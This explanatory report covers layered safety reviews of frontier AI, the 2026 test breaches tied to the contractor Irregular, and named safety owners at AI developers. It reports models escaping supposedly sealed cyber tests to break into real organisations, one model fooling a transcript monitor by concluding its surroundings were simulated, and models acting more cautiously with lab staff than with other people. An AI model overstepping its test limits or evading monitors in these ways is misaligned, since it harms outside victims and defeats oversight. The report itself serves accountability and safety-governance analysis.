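# Assigning responsibility and stating scope in layered safety reviews of frontier AI

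## Who reviews frontier AI systems and how gaps arise between them

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that performs at or near the best of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and outsiders check these models for dangers ranging from help with biological weapons to behaviour that escapes their operators' control. Several bodies may check the same system: the developer's safety team, its internal audit or compliance staff, outside evaluators, government testing institutes and the company's board. Layered review means these successive or parallel checks on one system.

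The layers of review developed separately, mostly through voluntary arrangements. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues found in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that outside evaluations typically run under confidential contracts whose terms regulators and the public rarely see, and that standards for the work are still at an early stage. The number of layers is growing nonetheless. In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary document. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), their pledges included working with an outside auditor or evaluator.

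More layers of review should catch more problems, and sometimes they do. But gaps can arise through mutual reliance, in which each reviewer trusts another to have checked something, so nobody may have checked it.

### What each reviewer sees and writes

The developer's safety team starts its review earliest and sees the most. The review normally has two stages, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers. In a capability assessment, the team tests whether the model crosses a danger threshold, for example by giving substantial help to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. If it does, the team adds safeguards, then runs a mitigation assessment to test whether they work and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

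The team writes up the results in a system card, which developers publish with a new model. Anthropic also publishes a risk report, which describes the risks of its models and explains why it judges them acceptable. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), this report appears online with some redactions. The chapter on misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has separate sections on limitations, considerations outside its scope, and the review that precedes internal use of a model. In another section, Claude, Anthropic's own model, reviews the assessment. Executives and the board read these documents, as do later reviewers, who usually start from the safety team's account.

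Internal audit or compliance staff instead check whether the company followed its own rules. They work from records of tests, approvals and exceptions, and normally report to executives or the board, so outsiders seldom see their findings. Outsiders also can't easily tell how far AI developers have built up this function. Brundage and colleagues found that third-party assessments rarely look at a developer's risk governance or safety culture, so a weak audit function could go unnoticed for a long time.

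Outside evaluators are non-government organisations, independent of the developer, that test its models or review its risk claims. METR, a nonprofit, measures how long a task a model can complete on its own, among other things. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, and SecureBio tests knowledge relevant to dangerous biology. Brundage and colleagues reported that by the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. A few get more. OpenAI has given some evaluators early checkpoints (versions of a model saved before its release), selected internal test results and models with fewer safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some could also read the model's chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before it answers.

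Evaluators report their findings to the developer first. OpenAI reviews and approves what its evaluators publish about this work, for confidentiality and accuracy, and often includes a summary in the system card. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a study of the risks from AI agents inside four companies, METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR wrote the public version. So the public and the developer often read different texts about the same review. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes how some organisations have now become embedded evaluators, whose staff work inside the developer with access to internal systems.

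Testing institutes are government bodies that test AI models. The main ones are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Developers agree to give them early access, and the institutes report weaknesses back. This extra layer of review can uncover new problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and found two new security vulnerabilities. CAISI at first thought they were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents to produce an attack that worked about half the time. The UK institute also writes for officials and the public. Its Frontier AI Trends Report draws on two years of tests and makes no policy recommendations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural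 report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

The board comes last and runs no tests, so everything it knows comes from the other layers or from executives. Brundage and colleagues want boards to receive full, unredacted audit reports while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's board must approve the risk report if the company's decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger its model adds to what already exists. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report in those cases. Since April 2026 the Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic's list of changes to the policy.

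### What outside assessments are for

How much an outside review adds depends on the job the developer gave the reviewer. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, the assessor examines the developer's work. It may re-run selected tests, especially those with results that were surprising or close to a threshold. It may ask whether a test measures the right thing, such as whether questions about pathogens measure the ability to make a weapon or only knowledge of microbiology. Or it may check whether the test results support the conclusion that the model is safe. The Forum acknowledges that a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when the tests run, and that documents describe the design the developer intended, which may differ from the safeguards in operation.

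In a robustness assessment, the assessor chooses the methods. It may run its own tasks or attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. The Forum argues that confidence in the model's safety should rise when several independent parties reach similar conclusions by different methods. This is right, but it depends mostly on the methods being different.

Supplementation means that outsiders give the developer expertise or extra labor. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI had specialists try their own biological scenarios and score how much the model would help an expert like themselves compared with a novice. This improves the developer's assessment but does not add a second one. Readers who see outside experts mentioned in a system card could easily miss the difference.

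The Forum says that third-party assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety processes. An association of developers has some reason to keep outside reviewers' role modest, but the claim is right, because an outside team cannot reproduce everything that hundreds of employees know. This arrangement is also how mutual reliance begins. Outside reviewers leave the groundwork to the developer, and the developer's staff may worry less about their own doubts because outside reviewers are coming.

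### Three gaps

Mutual reliance can leave three different gaps, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

One kind of gap arises when no reviewer examines something. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before public release. Apollo Research points out in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks can arise long before then, while the developer is already using the model internally, and that such tests could not have caught incidents like the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it wants to work as an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing holds because a test at the end of development cannot prevent harm that happened earlier. Gaps can also arise when reviewers lack the necessary skills. In *Can independent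 AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, as saying that an audit team cannot audit a development role for which it has no counterpart.

A gap can also arise within a review's scope, when reviewers accept evidence without testing it. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, it first modified the model itself to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside assessors reviewed the methods and results but did not repeat the experiment, which needs infrastructure that few organisations outside the big developers have. Their comments led OpenAI to change the procedure, but everyone downstream still depended on OpenAI having run the experiment properly. Reviewers also commonly take fixes on trust. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws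 in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI told METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, that it had patched the production vulnerabilities they found in its monitoring system, and that the two had not verified this when they published.

The last gap arises when nobody is responsible for a decision. Reviewers may examine everything and reach the right conclusions, yet no particular person has to act on them. Suppose a developer changes a model a month after an outside evaluator and a testing institute finish reviewing it. The safety team considers the change small. The product team assumes that the safety team would object if the earlier tests no longer applied. The evaluator and the institute don't know about the change, and the board has a report that was accurate when it arrived. The company is acting as if the old review covers the new model, although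 nobody has decided that it does. This example is invented, but the conditions for it are common. Brundage and colleagues found that companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access for a fresh assessment.

### Why three reviewers can be no better than one

A small calculation shows how much the gaps matter. Suppose a safety team, an outside evaluator and a testing institute review a model with one flaw, and each misses the flaw 20% of the time when it looks for it.

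If a safety team, an evaluator and an institute each have a 20% chance of missing a flaw and work independently, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%. If the evaluator and the institute simply accept the safety team's result, the chance is 20%, the same as if the safety team had worked alone. If the flaw lies outside all three scopes, they always miss it.

Real reviews fall between full independence and full acceptance. If the evaluator and the institute each independently accept the safety team's result unchecked with probability *r*, the probability that all three miss the flaw is 0.2 × (*r* + 0.2 × (1 − *r*))². This is 7.2% at *r* = 0.5. Even at *r* = 0.1 it is 1.6%, about double the figure for independent work.

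Scope can matter more than either. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the flaw lies where none of the three reviewers looks, and that their reviews are otherwise fully independent. The total chance of missing it is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.008, or about 5.8%. Adding a fourth reviewer with the same scope lowers this only to 5.2%. Keeping three reviewers but halving the unexamined area lowers it to 3.3%.

The 20% is an assumption, and a real miss rate would vary with the subject, the reviewer, and probably the number of reviewers, since people who know that others are checking may check less carefully. Even so, three independent reviewers would do worse than one careful reviewer only if each of their miss rates rose from 20% to about 58% or more. Reviewers are more likely to lose the benefit of having several reviewers by accepting results without checking them.

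A long list of reviewers also gives little indication of how many looked at any one subject. In 2025 OpenAI gave the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that surveys AI companies on safety, the names of the five outside bodies that had tested its o3 model before release. The right-hand column applies the assumed 20% miss rate to these bodies as if they worked independently, and leaves out OpenAI's own tests.

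| Subject | Outside testers of o3 | Chance that all miss a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber capabilities | US institute, UK institute, Pattern Labs | 0.8% |
| Biological capabilities | US institute, UK institute | 4% |
| Autonomy | UK institute, METR | 4% |
| Chemical capabilities | UK institute | 20% |
| Early version of the safeguards | UK institute | 20% |
| Reward hacking (gaming the measure of success) | METR | 20% |
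| Scheming and strategic deception | Apollo Research | 20% |

The five reviewers gave one subject three outside checks and four subjects one each. None of the listed reviewers examined OpenAI's internal use of the model or OpenAI's decision procedures, though the survey question concerned only tests of the model. The longest continuous access any evaluator had was a little over two weeks. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI divided the work again in November 2026, giving four assessors different parts of its alignment and monitoring work. Dividing the work is sensible and probably unavoidable with so few qualified people, and it lets reviewers cover more subjects, but a subject gets a second opinion only if their assignments overlap.

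Overlap does not guarantee independence either. Reviewers who study the same checkpoint and read the same developer documents can make the same mistake even if they never communicate. They can also use methods that share a weakness. Krywko reports that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, found that frontier models adapt their behaviour to the person they believe they are talking to, and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI labs. The effects were small on average. But if a model behaves better for testers in general, three test teams may all see the same good behaviour, and the calculation that gave 0.8% no longer applies.

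Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had fatal crashes in 2018 and 2019, as an example of excessive self-certification and deference under commercial pressure. The regulator was a second layer of review, but it had left much of the checking to the manufacturer.

Six remedies recur in financial auditing, safety regulation and proposals for AI:

- An accountable owner, a named person who must answer for a defined safety decision or risk and has the authority to act on it, addresses a decision nobody owned.
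- A lead reviewer, who answers for the combined conclusion when several reviewers have each examined a part, has a reason to look for a matter nobody examined and to test an input everybody took on trust.
- Published exclusions, meaning matters within the subject of a review that the reviewer did not examine, bring to light a matter nobody examined.
- Stated levels of assurance tell readers how much work stands behind a conclusion, and so how far it rests on an input everybody took on trust.
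- Reliance disclaimers, which state who may not rely on a report or for what purposes, aim to stop a later reviewer from turning it into an input everybody took on trust.
- Independent funding and selection make it easier for reviewers to pursue a matter nobody examined, or to challenge an input everybody took on trust, when the developer would prefer that they did not.

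## Who was responsible for containment in the 2026 test breaches

In 2026, AI models broke into the computers of real organisations during tests of their hacking skills. The tests should have run in sealed environments with no internet access. Anthropic, Meta and Google all reported such breaches, and all three had used the same contractor, the Israeli firm Irregular. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in a test that OpenAI ran itself, so responsibility in that case is a separate question.

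The breaches are a useful case of mutual reliance because the job was simple to describe. Someone had to seal the environment, and someone should have verified the seal before each run and watched the runs. Someone also had to tell the victims afterwards. Either the developer or the contractor could have done most of this.

Irregular began in 2023 as Pattern Labs and tested OpenAI's o3 under that name. Developers give it models before release, and it checks whether the models can find and exploit security weaknesses. OpenAI also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular for an incident in which OpenAI's agents reached the internet, according to ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’*. Irregular had about 35 employees in August, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. This small firm was holding unreleased models from at least four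 of the largest AI developers.

### What the developers disclosed

Anthropic found its breaches by searching its own records. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company began the search on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the three victims. It had reached two of them when it published its account on 30 July, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

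Telling the victims three days after finding the breaches was fairly quick. But Irregular, which ran the faulty environment, did not hear about the problem until four days after Anthropic first saw signs of it. Irregular also runs many developers' models at the same time, and nobody has said publicly whether other companies' tests continued in that environment during those four days.

In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth breach, from January, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had relied on AI agents for speed and missed a set of transcripts, the records of what a model did during a test. Anthropic found them in August while gathering material for an independent review by METR, before METR had started work. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. It had notified all the affected parties by the time it published,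 but gave no further details, according to CNA's *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review*.

Meta said much less. On 5 August a spokesperson confirmed that a Muse Spark model had broken into another company's systems, and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", as Gold reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). Meta had learned of the breach from Irregular and promised a full retrospective once it had the facts. The spokesperson did not say when the test took place or whether anybody had told the victim.

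Google confirmed in September that its Gemini model had attacked real organisations during an Irregular test in May. According to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, Google maintains that the attack caused no damage, and the models stopped by themselves after recognising that a site was real. Globes does not mention anyone noticing and stepping in. If nobody did, the last safeguard was the tested model's own behaviour.

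The table shows who did what. "Not stated" marks a question not answered in Anthropic's posts, Meta's August statement or, for Google, Globes' report. Meta or Google may answer some of these questions in a fuller statement.

| Question | Anthropic, disclosed in July | Anthropic, disclosed in September | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set up the isolation? | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular |
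| Who should have verified it? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who watched the runs? | Anthropic generally sampled transcripts afterwards; Irregular's role not stated | Same as for the July cases | Not stated | Not stated |
| Who noticed the breach? | Anthropic, on 23–24 July | Anthropic, in August | Irregular told Meta; who first noticed is not stated | Not stated |
| Who told the victims? | Anthropic, from 27 July | Anthropic, by 9 September | Not stated | Not stated |
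| How long did discovery take? | About three months for the earliest breach | About seven months | Not stated | Not stated |
| When did the public learn of it? | 30 July | 9 September | 5 August | September, about four months after the test |

The verification row is the most important one, and it is empty. In these accounts, all the developers say whose environment was faulty, but none says whose job it was to find the fault before a test began.

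### What Irregular said

Irregular accepted early on that its environment was at fault. In August it told CNN that the Meta breach had the same cause as the ones Anthropic had disclosed, and that there were no open issues. In September its chief executive, Dan Lahav, told Globes that there had been "one failure on our end", a configuration error in an operating environment that serves several tests, and that this error had caused all the breaches.

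His co-founder, Omer Nevo, assigned part of the responsibility to Anthropic. He said the incident in which Claude published malicious software resulted from the combination of the two companies' environments. According to Nevo, Anthropic had given the model instructions that Irregular could not see, and these led it to misidentify its environment.

Nevo has an obvious interest in sharing the blame, but Anthropic's account supports him on the instructions. Anthropic told Claude in its prompt that there was no internet access, but Irregular controlled whether that was true. Nevo says Irregular couldn't see that statement. Anthropic evidently hadn't checked the environment carefully enough to know that it was false. Anybody who compared the prompt with the environment would have found the fault before the test.

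The January breach also involved a fault in Anthropic's own evaluation harness, the software that runs a model through a test. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Claude broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task, and that Anthropic found the fault.

By November, Lahav was blaming human error and time pressure. He said Irregular had not set up its isolation guards as intended for the specific tests, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He called the fix very straightforward and said it took place on "the same day where everything happened". He must have meant the day Irregular learned of the error, since Anthropic's earliest breach happened in January and Anthropic didn't notify Irregular until 27 July. Time pressure can explain a mistake made on one day, but it doesn't explain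 well why nobody found the mistake over the following six months.

Bloomberg also pointed out that Lahav has disclosed few technical details. His 11,000-word blog post in August was mostly about the future of AI security. Irregular promised a white paper on how to contain such tests safely. OpenAI and Anthropic said in August that they were still working with the firm, and Nevo says it has lost no clients.

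### What changed afterwards

Anthropic has published by far the most detail about its changes. It paused outside cyber evaluations of its unreleased models and resumed them under new rules, which it set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards must now commit to a set of practices:

- Tests run without internet access by default, and somebody verifies this configuration before every evaluation.
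- Before a test, the partner has the model try to escape from the environment under close human supervision. It also confirms that the task has a solution, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look for targets elsewhere.
- The prompt states which targets and actions are in scope.
- The partner monitors the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor ends the exercise and alerts a person.

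The new rules for prompts address the problem that Nevo described. Anthropic wants partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new sentence is an instruction, so it still applies if the contractor has made a mistake.

The rules are weaker on verification. Anthropic wrote that the configuration "should be verified before every evaluation begins" but did not name who should do it. The rules are addressed to outside partners, so presumably each partner checks its own environment. In July Anthropic had also promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors. That adds a second check if Anthropic's staff test the isolation themselves or at least review evidence of the partner's test. If partners only have to sign the rules, Anthropic is still relying on their assurances.

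When Anthropic ran its monitors on the transcripts of the breaches, the new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning after a run missed the case in which Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software. Mythos 5 had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted this. Whoever is responsible for watching the runs therefore also has to test the monitors.

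In its August statement, Meta promised a retrospective but announced no changes to its testing. Globes does not report any changes at Google. Irregular says it has corrected the configuration.

### Did anybody own verification?

The failure may have occurred because nobody had the job of verifying the isolation, in which case naming an owner should help. If somebody had the job and did it badly, naming an owner will change little, and a company needs a better check or a second one.

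For Anthropic, I would put most weight on its own admissions in August.

 

Anthropic said it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment itself. It said the layers it lacked included a process for verifying that a sealed environment is actually sealed. It also said its containment work earlier in the year had overlooked evaluations, "third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic would probably not have described itself this way if it had assigned somebody to verify Irregular's isolation, so it looks as if nobody there was responsible for doing so.

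Irregular may still have been responsible for verifying the isolation, since its contract may have required it to test its own setup. If so, it did that job badly. Lahav's remark that the guards were not set up as intended suggests that Irregular failed to carry out an agreed plan. But the remark is evidence about who set up the isolation, which nobody disputes. Verifying the isolation is a separate job, and the people who set it up are badly placed to find their own mistakes.

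Anthropic attributed the open internet access to a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner", which makes responsibility harder to assign. A source told Gold that models have limited internet access in some test environments, to imitate real conditions. If Irregular believed that these tests allowed access, its own check would have found nothing wrong. To catch the mistake, someone who knew both sides of the arrangement would have had to check the setup against what Anthropic had asked for.

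Anthropic did do some of the work of watching the runs. It monitored some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. It also said that both companies could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, so this work was done badly, at least in part. The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the network logs, and wrote on 2 September that the company's reply had not addressed the question.

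The evidence on Meta supports only the narrower conclusion that Irregular was responsible for setting up the isolation and did it badly. Meta blamed Irregular for the misconfiguration, but this does not show that Irregular alone had to verify the isolation. In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) questioned the company's own containment, its real-time detection of anomalies and its process for authorising tests with reduced safeguards. These are fair questions, since Meta supplied the model. Meta learned of the breach from its contractor, so it either wasn't watching the run or missed the attack, and its statement doesn't make clear which.

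Google's case is the least clear. Irregular's environment was again at fault, but Globes' report contains nothing about who had to verify it.

The number of developers involved is some evidence that verification was missing more widely. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) lists Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies whose models reached the internet from tests with Irregular, and Google later joined them. Irregular says that Anthropic was the first to discover the shared fault. If each developer had competently checked the isolation before handing over a model, they would probably not all have missed the fault. This argument is weaker if the developers had no right to inspect Irregular's systems, but in that case they had accepted its isolation on trust.

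METR may be able to settle the question for Anthropic. Its eight-week agreement with the company, which the two can extend, gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the breaches and to employees, who may share confidential information. METR's 5 November report on Anthropic's use of AI in research is separate from this investigation, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The most useful documents would be the contracts with Irregular, which Anthropic's July and August posts and Meta's statement do not quote.

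## Named safety owners at AI developers

Anthropic had a named safety owner throughout the period of the breaches. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, has provided for a Responsible Scaling Officer since 2023. Yet nobody at the company seems to have been responsible for verifying that Irregular's test environments were sealed. An accountable owner answers only for the decision or risk that the company defines, so the wording of that definition matters a lot.

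### What Anthropic's officer decides

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the officer is a member of staff who is responsible for implementing the policy. The duties include, but are not limited to:

- proposing updates to the policy when it needs them;
- approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, based on Anthropic's risk assessments;
- reviewing major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy;
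- overseeing how the company implements the policy, including whether the work gets enough resources;
- receiving and dealing with reports that somebody may have broken the policy;
- making judgement calls on what the policy means and how it applies.

None of these duties explicitly covers the containment of tests. The officer might have had to review the contract with Irregular if Anthropic considered it major. But someone comparing a contract with a policy on catastrophic risk could easily fail to ask who confirms that a network connection is off.

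The officer shares the biggest decisions with the chief executive. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. Its experts draft the report, and other staff look for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the officer then receive the draft and the criticism, and together make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They then promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

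The policy has no rule for a disagreement between the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Since the officer has to approve relevant decisions, the natural reading is that both must agree. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads it that way in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which lists the chief science officer (who became the Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024), the chief executive, the board and the Trust as veto points on big advances in capability. A less generous reading is that the chief executive decides, because the officer is one of his executives. The policy gives the officer no fixed term and the board no say in who holds the post, so an officer who refused too often could presumably lose it.

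Anthropic can also release a model between risk reports. If the model is significantly more capable than those the company has already analysed, it has to publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not describe joint approval of that analysis. Approval therefore depends on the officer's general duty to approve "relevant" decisions, and the officer also interprets the word "relevant".

The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report only when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. If Anthropic thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and its case rests even partly on marginal risk, it must write an extra analysis of its competitors and of the benefits of continuing. Marginal risk can therefore matter enough to require this analysis but not enough to require the board's approval. The officer presumably decides which requirements apply in a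 given case, and is also one of the two people whose decision the board would be checking.

GovAI suggested a simpler trigger, requiring board approval before Anthropic deploys any model above a certain level of capability. Capability is also hard to measure, but this trigger would be better because a company can dispute how much weight it gave to one line of reasoning much more easily than it can dispute a published test result.

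The complaints process is stronger. Anthropic staff can report possible breaches of the policy anonymously or under their own names. They can choose who receives the report, including the officer or at least one executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic must investigate promptly, record its findings and protect the person who complained. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, including unfounded ones, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that carries a material safety risk.

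This covers an officer who breaks the rules, but it does less about one who follows them and makes a bad call, because poor judgement within the officer's powers is not a breach. Employees who see a bad call coming have to rely on the internal criticism of the risk report. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version, so a fair number of people could notice a bad call.

### The post since 2023

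Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who was then chief technology officer, held the post for its first year. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over in October 2024, according to Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024). Both officers had another large job, and the company also advertised for a Head of Responsible Scaling to coordinate the many teams involved, which would leave much of the daily work to someone else. The current policy does not name the officer, but Mowshowitz's list of veto points suggests that the chief science officer still held the post when version 3.0 appeared in February 2026.

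The October 2024 announcement also included Anthropic's first review of its own compliance, which covered McCandlish's year in the role. The company had finished one set of tests three days late. It had run some tests without standard techniques for getting the best performance out of a model, so the results could have understated the model's abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and its decision to publish them is a good sign. But it responded to the late tests partly by extending the interval between tests from three months to six. The officer proposes policy changes together with the chief executive, so the person responsible for meeting a deadline can also help to extend it.

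The same update made the officer's judgement more important. Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance and instead required a broader argument that a model was far enough from a danger threshold. It reasoned that fixed tests can miss new risks, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that safety measures now depended on "the personal judgment of Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan". Amodei is the chief executive. That description is fair, since the two men's judgement had replaced a rule that outsiders could check. Anthropic's reasons for dropping fixed tests are also reasonable, but relying on judgement instead makes the choice of those two people matter more.

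The version in force in 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), gave the officer a wider job than the current one does.

| Matter | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the officer is responsible for | Reducing catastrophic risk, mainly through a well-designed and well-implemented policy | Implementing the policy |
| Extra testing | The officer could order a full assessment of a model | No such power listed |
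| Missing safeguards | The officer and chief executive could approve interim measures of equal strength | No such power listed |
| Serious breaches of the policy | The officer had to tell the board promptly | The company has to tell the board promptly |
| Decision to proceed | The board and Trust heard before the company moved forward under stronger safeguards | The board and Trust hear promptly after approval of the risk report |
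| Staff reports of breaches | Went to the officer, with a route to the board for complaints about the officer | Staff choose among recipients, with a board member available for complaints about the officer |

The change in the first row matters most. If catastrophic risk rises while the company follows every rule in its policy, an officer responsible for reducing that risk has failed, even though one responsible for implementing the policy would not have. Few people will test that difference in practice, but it affects which concerns an officer feels obliged to raise.

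The officer also lost some support from the rules. As GovAI pointed out, version 3.0 removed the language that implied a pause if Anthropic could not keep risks acceptable. An officer who wanted to stop a model in 2025 could point to that language. Now the officer mostly has to rely on persuasion, except in a few cases that depend on competitors. For example, Anthropic has committed to delay a model that could automate AI research if it has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that the risk is contained. GovAI still thought the rewrite was better than keeping a promise the company would not have honoured, and that may be right.

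The change in when the board is notified is smaller but has a practical effect, because directors cannot stop a decision they hear about afterwards. Anthropic has also had to brief the Trust regularly since April 2026, so the trustees may learn about a plan while it can still be changed.

In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The chief executive announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The pause is good evidence that Anthropic is willing to hold models back, but it is weak evidence of the officer's power. A better test would be a case in which the officer says no and the chief executive says yes, and the policy does not require Anthropic to publish such a case.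 *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also proposes five principles for AI legislation, including testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. None of the five is specifically about who inside a company must answer for a decision.

### Who has the job at other developers

Most other large developers assign the job to a group. This comparison uses the frameworks they published in 2025, and some details have probably changed. Developers revise these documents often, and Anthropic alone issued five versions between February and July 2026.

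OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) centres on the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff from across the company. The group reviews evidence about dangerous capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to deploy and can reject the advice. A board committee can review these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The group has a chair and OpenAI has a head of preparedness, but neither has the final say on a release.

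Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) gives corporate governance bodies the decision on whether to release a model that reaches a danger threshold. The February 2025 version lists DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council as examples. Google can't make such a model generally available until the appropriate body accepts the safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. But the framework doesn't specify which of the three would act, so somebody outside Google wouldn't know whom to ask.

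Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), a leadership team reviews the remaining risk and approves the release, asks for more testing or requires more safeguards. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or to their delegates. Microsoft also places the framework under its ordinary internal audit and board oversight, an advantage of being an older company with a large compliance department.

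xAI comes closest to the idea of one owner for one risk. In its *Risk Management Framework* (2025), it wrote that it intended to designate risk owners for areas such as weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control. The owners are responsible for reducing the risk in their area. This is more specific than Anthropic's arrangement, and it would be easier to see from it who should have checked something. But an intention to designate owners is not a list of owners, and the job of reducing a risk does not automatically come with a right to stop a product.

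| Developer | Who has the job | What they decide | Can they stop a release? | To whom do they answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan from October 2024) | Adequacy of the risk report and later plans, jointly with the chief executive | Probably, but there is no rule for a disagreement | Reporting line not stated; the board and Trust receive the joint decision |
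| OpenAI | The Safety Advisory Group | What to recommend on risk and safeguards | No, the chief executive or his designate decides | Company leadership, with board oversight |
| Google DeepMind | Several councils | Whether a safety case is adequate | Yes, for models that reach a danger threshold | Google's corporate governance; no individual identified |
| Meta | A leadership team | Whether to approve, test more or add safeguards | Yes | Company management; no individual identified |
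| xAI | Risk owners for separate areas | How to reduce the risk in their area | No explicit veto | Presumably company management |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | Whether to approve deployment | Yes | The board, with internal audit as a check |

The people with the clearest power to stop a release are mostly executives who also want it to happen, while those whose main job is safety mostly give advice. Anthropic's officer combines both roles, which makes the position unusually strong but also creates an unusual conflict of interest.

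### The EU's four roles and internal audit

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) offers a way out of this. The Code is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter covers systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm from the most capable models, and assigns four roles:

- Oversight belongs to a committee of the board in its supervisory function, or to another suitable independent body. It supervises how the company assesses and reduces the risk.
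- Ownership belongs to executives who run the activities that create the risk, such as the head of research or the head of product. They manage the risk and pass parts of the job to operational managers.
- Support and monitoring belongs to at least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer. This person helps the owners and checks on them, and may not also run research or product development.
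- Assurance belongs to somebody such as a head of internal audit, who tells the board or another independent body whether the whole arrangement works.

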